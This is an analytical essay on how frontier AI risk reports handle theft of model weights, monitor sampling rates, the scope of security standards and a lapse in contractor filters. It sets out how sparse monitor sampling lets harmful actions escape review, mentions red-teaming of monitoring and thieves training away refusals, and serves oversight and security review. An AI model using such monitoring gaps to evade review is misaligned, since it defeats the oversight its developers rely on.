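How much risk a theft adds depends on how well the safeguard it removes had been working. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating all happened in traffic that its monitors sampled at a rate of only 0.2 per cent. At that rate, the monitors would have about a 10 per cent chance of examining even one of 50 harmful actions. Anthropic sampled some other traffic far more heavily, so a thief who used the stolen model for that kind of work would escape a much better safeguard.

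Both reports cover internal models, which is a strength. But Model 2 hadn't gone through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests, so there was less evidence about its limits than there was for released models. It is probably also the model a thief would most want.

The outside checks mostly covered subjects other than theft. METR reviewed the February argument about automated research, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review the August section on misalignment. The review took 24 minutes and described the section as candid and one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". None of these checks tested whether a thief could take the weights. In version 3 of its policy, Anthropic promised only to "work towards" comprehensive outside review of its risk reports, as thezvi notes.

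### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI answers fewer of the questions in its public documents. The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026) reports that Astra has a Critical rating for hacking. That rating describes what the model can do, so it would apply equally to a stolen copy. Most of the safeguards that supported Astra's release wouldn't restrain a thief for long.

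OpenAI did not name any class of attacker that Astra's security should stop, so a reviewer can't tell which attackers are out of scope. Anthropic's list of the attackers it excludes is more alarming but also more useful, because hospitals, banks and governments can plan around it. OpenAI does better on internal models, since its security requirements for Astra applied before release. The outside evidence on OpenAI's weight security is still mainly the disputed SL3 reviews.

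OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss is a good example of what is missing. A developer could publish the same kind of estimate for a closed model, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is a policy that doesn't rate particular models, so it mainly helps with the question about scope. The security level it recommends for models that can hack, roughly SL2, offers no assurance against theft by crime syndicates or states. The Hacker News reports that Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber for trusted defenders in September 2026. Choosing customers carefully protects people only while no one else can run the model. The framework doesn't show how well Google secures this model's weights, but if they were secured at SL2, a complete risk rating would have to include what a crime syndicate could do with them.

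### The dispute over cloud partners

Even a clear security standard can leave readers unsure which attackers it covers. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excluded "sophisticated insiders", but before May 2025 Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

In an online exchange, a critic argued that Anthropic was probably not meeting the standard. Some of the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models also build competing ones. The critic understood Anthropic to be counting people at those companies with authorised access to the weights, possibly including top executives, as sophisticated insiders. On that reading, the standard didn't cover hundreds of people outside Anthropic who had both the opportunity and a motive to take the weights. The critic hadn't expected this, because the policy elsewhere dealt with vendors and the company's own workforce under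 separate headings.

An Anthropic employee replied that the standard does cover partners' staff who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them and was broadly meeting the letter and spirit of its standard. Anthropic would still treat a theft by someone outside the standard's scope as a security incident. But the employee wasn't responsible for the judgement and didn't know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners' controls.

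The critic still doubted that the weights were safe from partners' staff, but conceded that the number of outsiders with authorised access might be in the tens. Neither side produced evidence that could settle the question. The reply clarifies part of the definition, and it is reasonable to treat a technician without access differently from an administrator who has it. But a reviewer can't mark either group as "not exposed" based only on one employee's impression.

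The risk of theft depends heavily on how many people have access to the weights, and also on what they are permitted to do with them. If each person had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of taking the weights in a year, the total chance of theft would be about 2 per cent with 20 people and 18 per cent with 200. Some people may be permitted to use the weights on one machine but not to move them to another. A reviewer should ask each developer how many people at each partner can use or move the weights, and whether the developer would know if they did.

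### The corrected February rating

In August, Anthropic raised its February risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons to "low" because its biological filters hadn't run on its contractors' platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access and had around 133 million exchanges with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic added in a footnote that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

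Anthropic had no logs from the filters, so it had to search the stored conversations afterwards. Its Claude Sonnet 5 model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks the lapse very probably didn't raise real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

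No weights left the company in this lapse, because the contractors used the models through a platform. The search therefore provides little evidence about theft. A thief would have as much time as they liked with the model and could also train away its refusals.

The February mistake was that the rating applied to all use of the models, while Anthropic's description of the filters was accurate only for ordinary customers. Anthropic later acknowledged that it hadn't considered misuse on its contractor platforms. A rating that ignores stolen copies has the same flaw. Anthropic also concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about, which is a good reason to widen the uncertainty in all its ratings.

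The correction is also a precedent for presumed exposure. Anthropic raised the rating because contractors could have misused the models with no filters in place, even though it found no sign that any had. Similarly, it raised its misalignment rating to "low" because of uncertainty, though it maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". A developer willing to make these changes could also raise a rating because a state service may have its weights.

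### Common errors and their signs

| Error | Sign | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Treating "out of scope" as "no risk" | The developer excludes an attacker in the security chapter and never mentions it in the ratings | An estimate of what that attacker could do with the weights |
| Counting one protection twice | The same control appears as a reason why theft is unlikely and as a reason why a stolen copy would do little harm | A list that assigns each control to one input |
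| Citing marginal risk without the absolute figure | Phrases such as "adds little" or "comparable to available models", with no total | Both figures, with the comparison model named |
| Keeping a rating after its support has changed | The same rating as last time, next to a new threshold or weaker test evidence | The reasons for the old and new ratings, side by side |

Counting a protection twice is the hardest of these to notice, because each statement sounds reasonable alone. In the running example, a state service with a 50 per cent chance of theft accounts for 22 units of risk. If encryption halves the chance of theft, the risk falls to 13. A developer that also halves the harm from a stolen copy, because the copy would be encrypted, gets 8. That is too low, since the lower chance of theft already allows for thieves who can't open the file.

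A risk report can blur marginal and absolute risk even when the developer considers both. Anthropic's February report discusses both, but its summary table gives each threat a single rating without labelling it marginal or absolute. A reader who sees only "very low" can't tell whether the world is safe from such models or whether Anthropic's models add little to a danger that already exists. This matters more now that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to bring the absolute risk from its models down to acceptable levels whatever other developers did.
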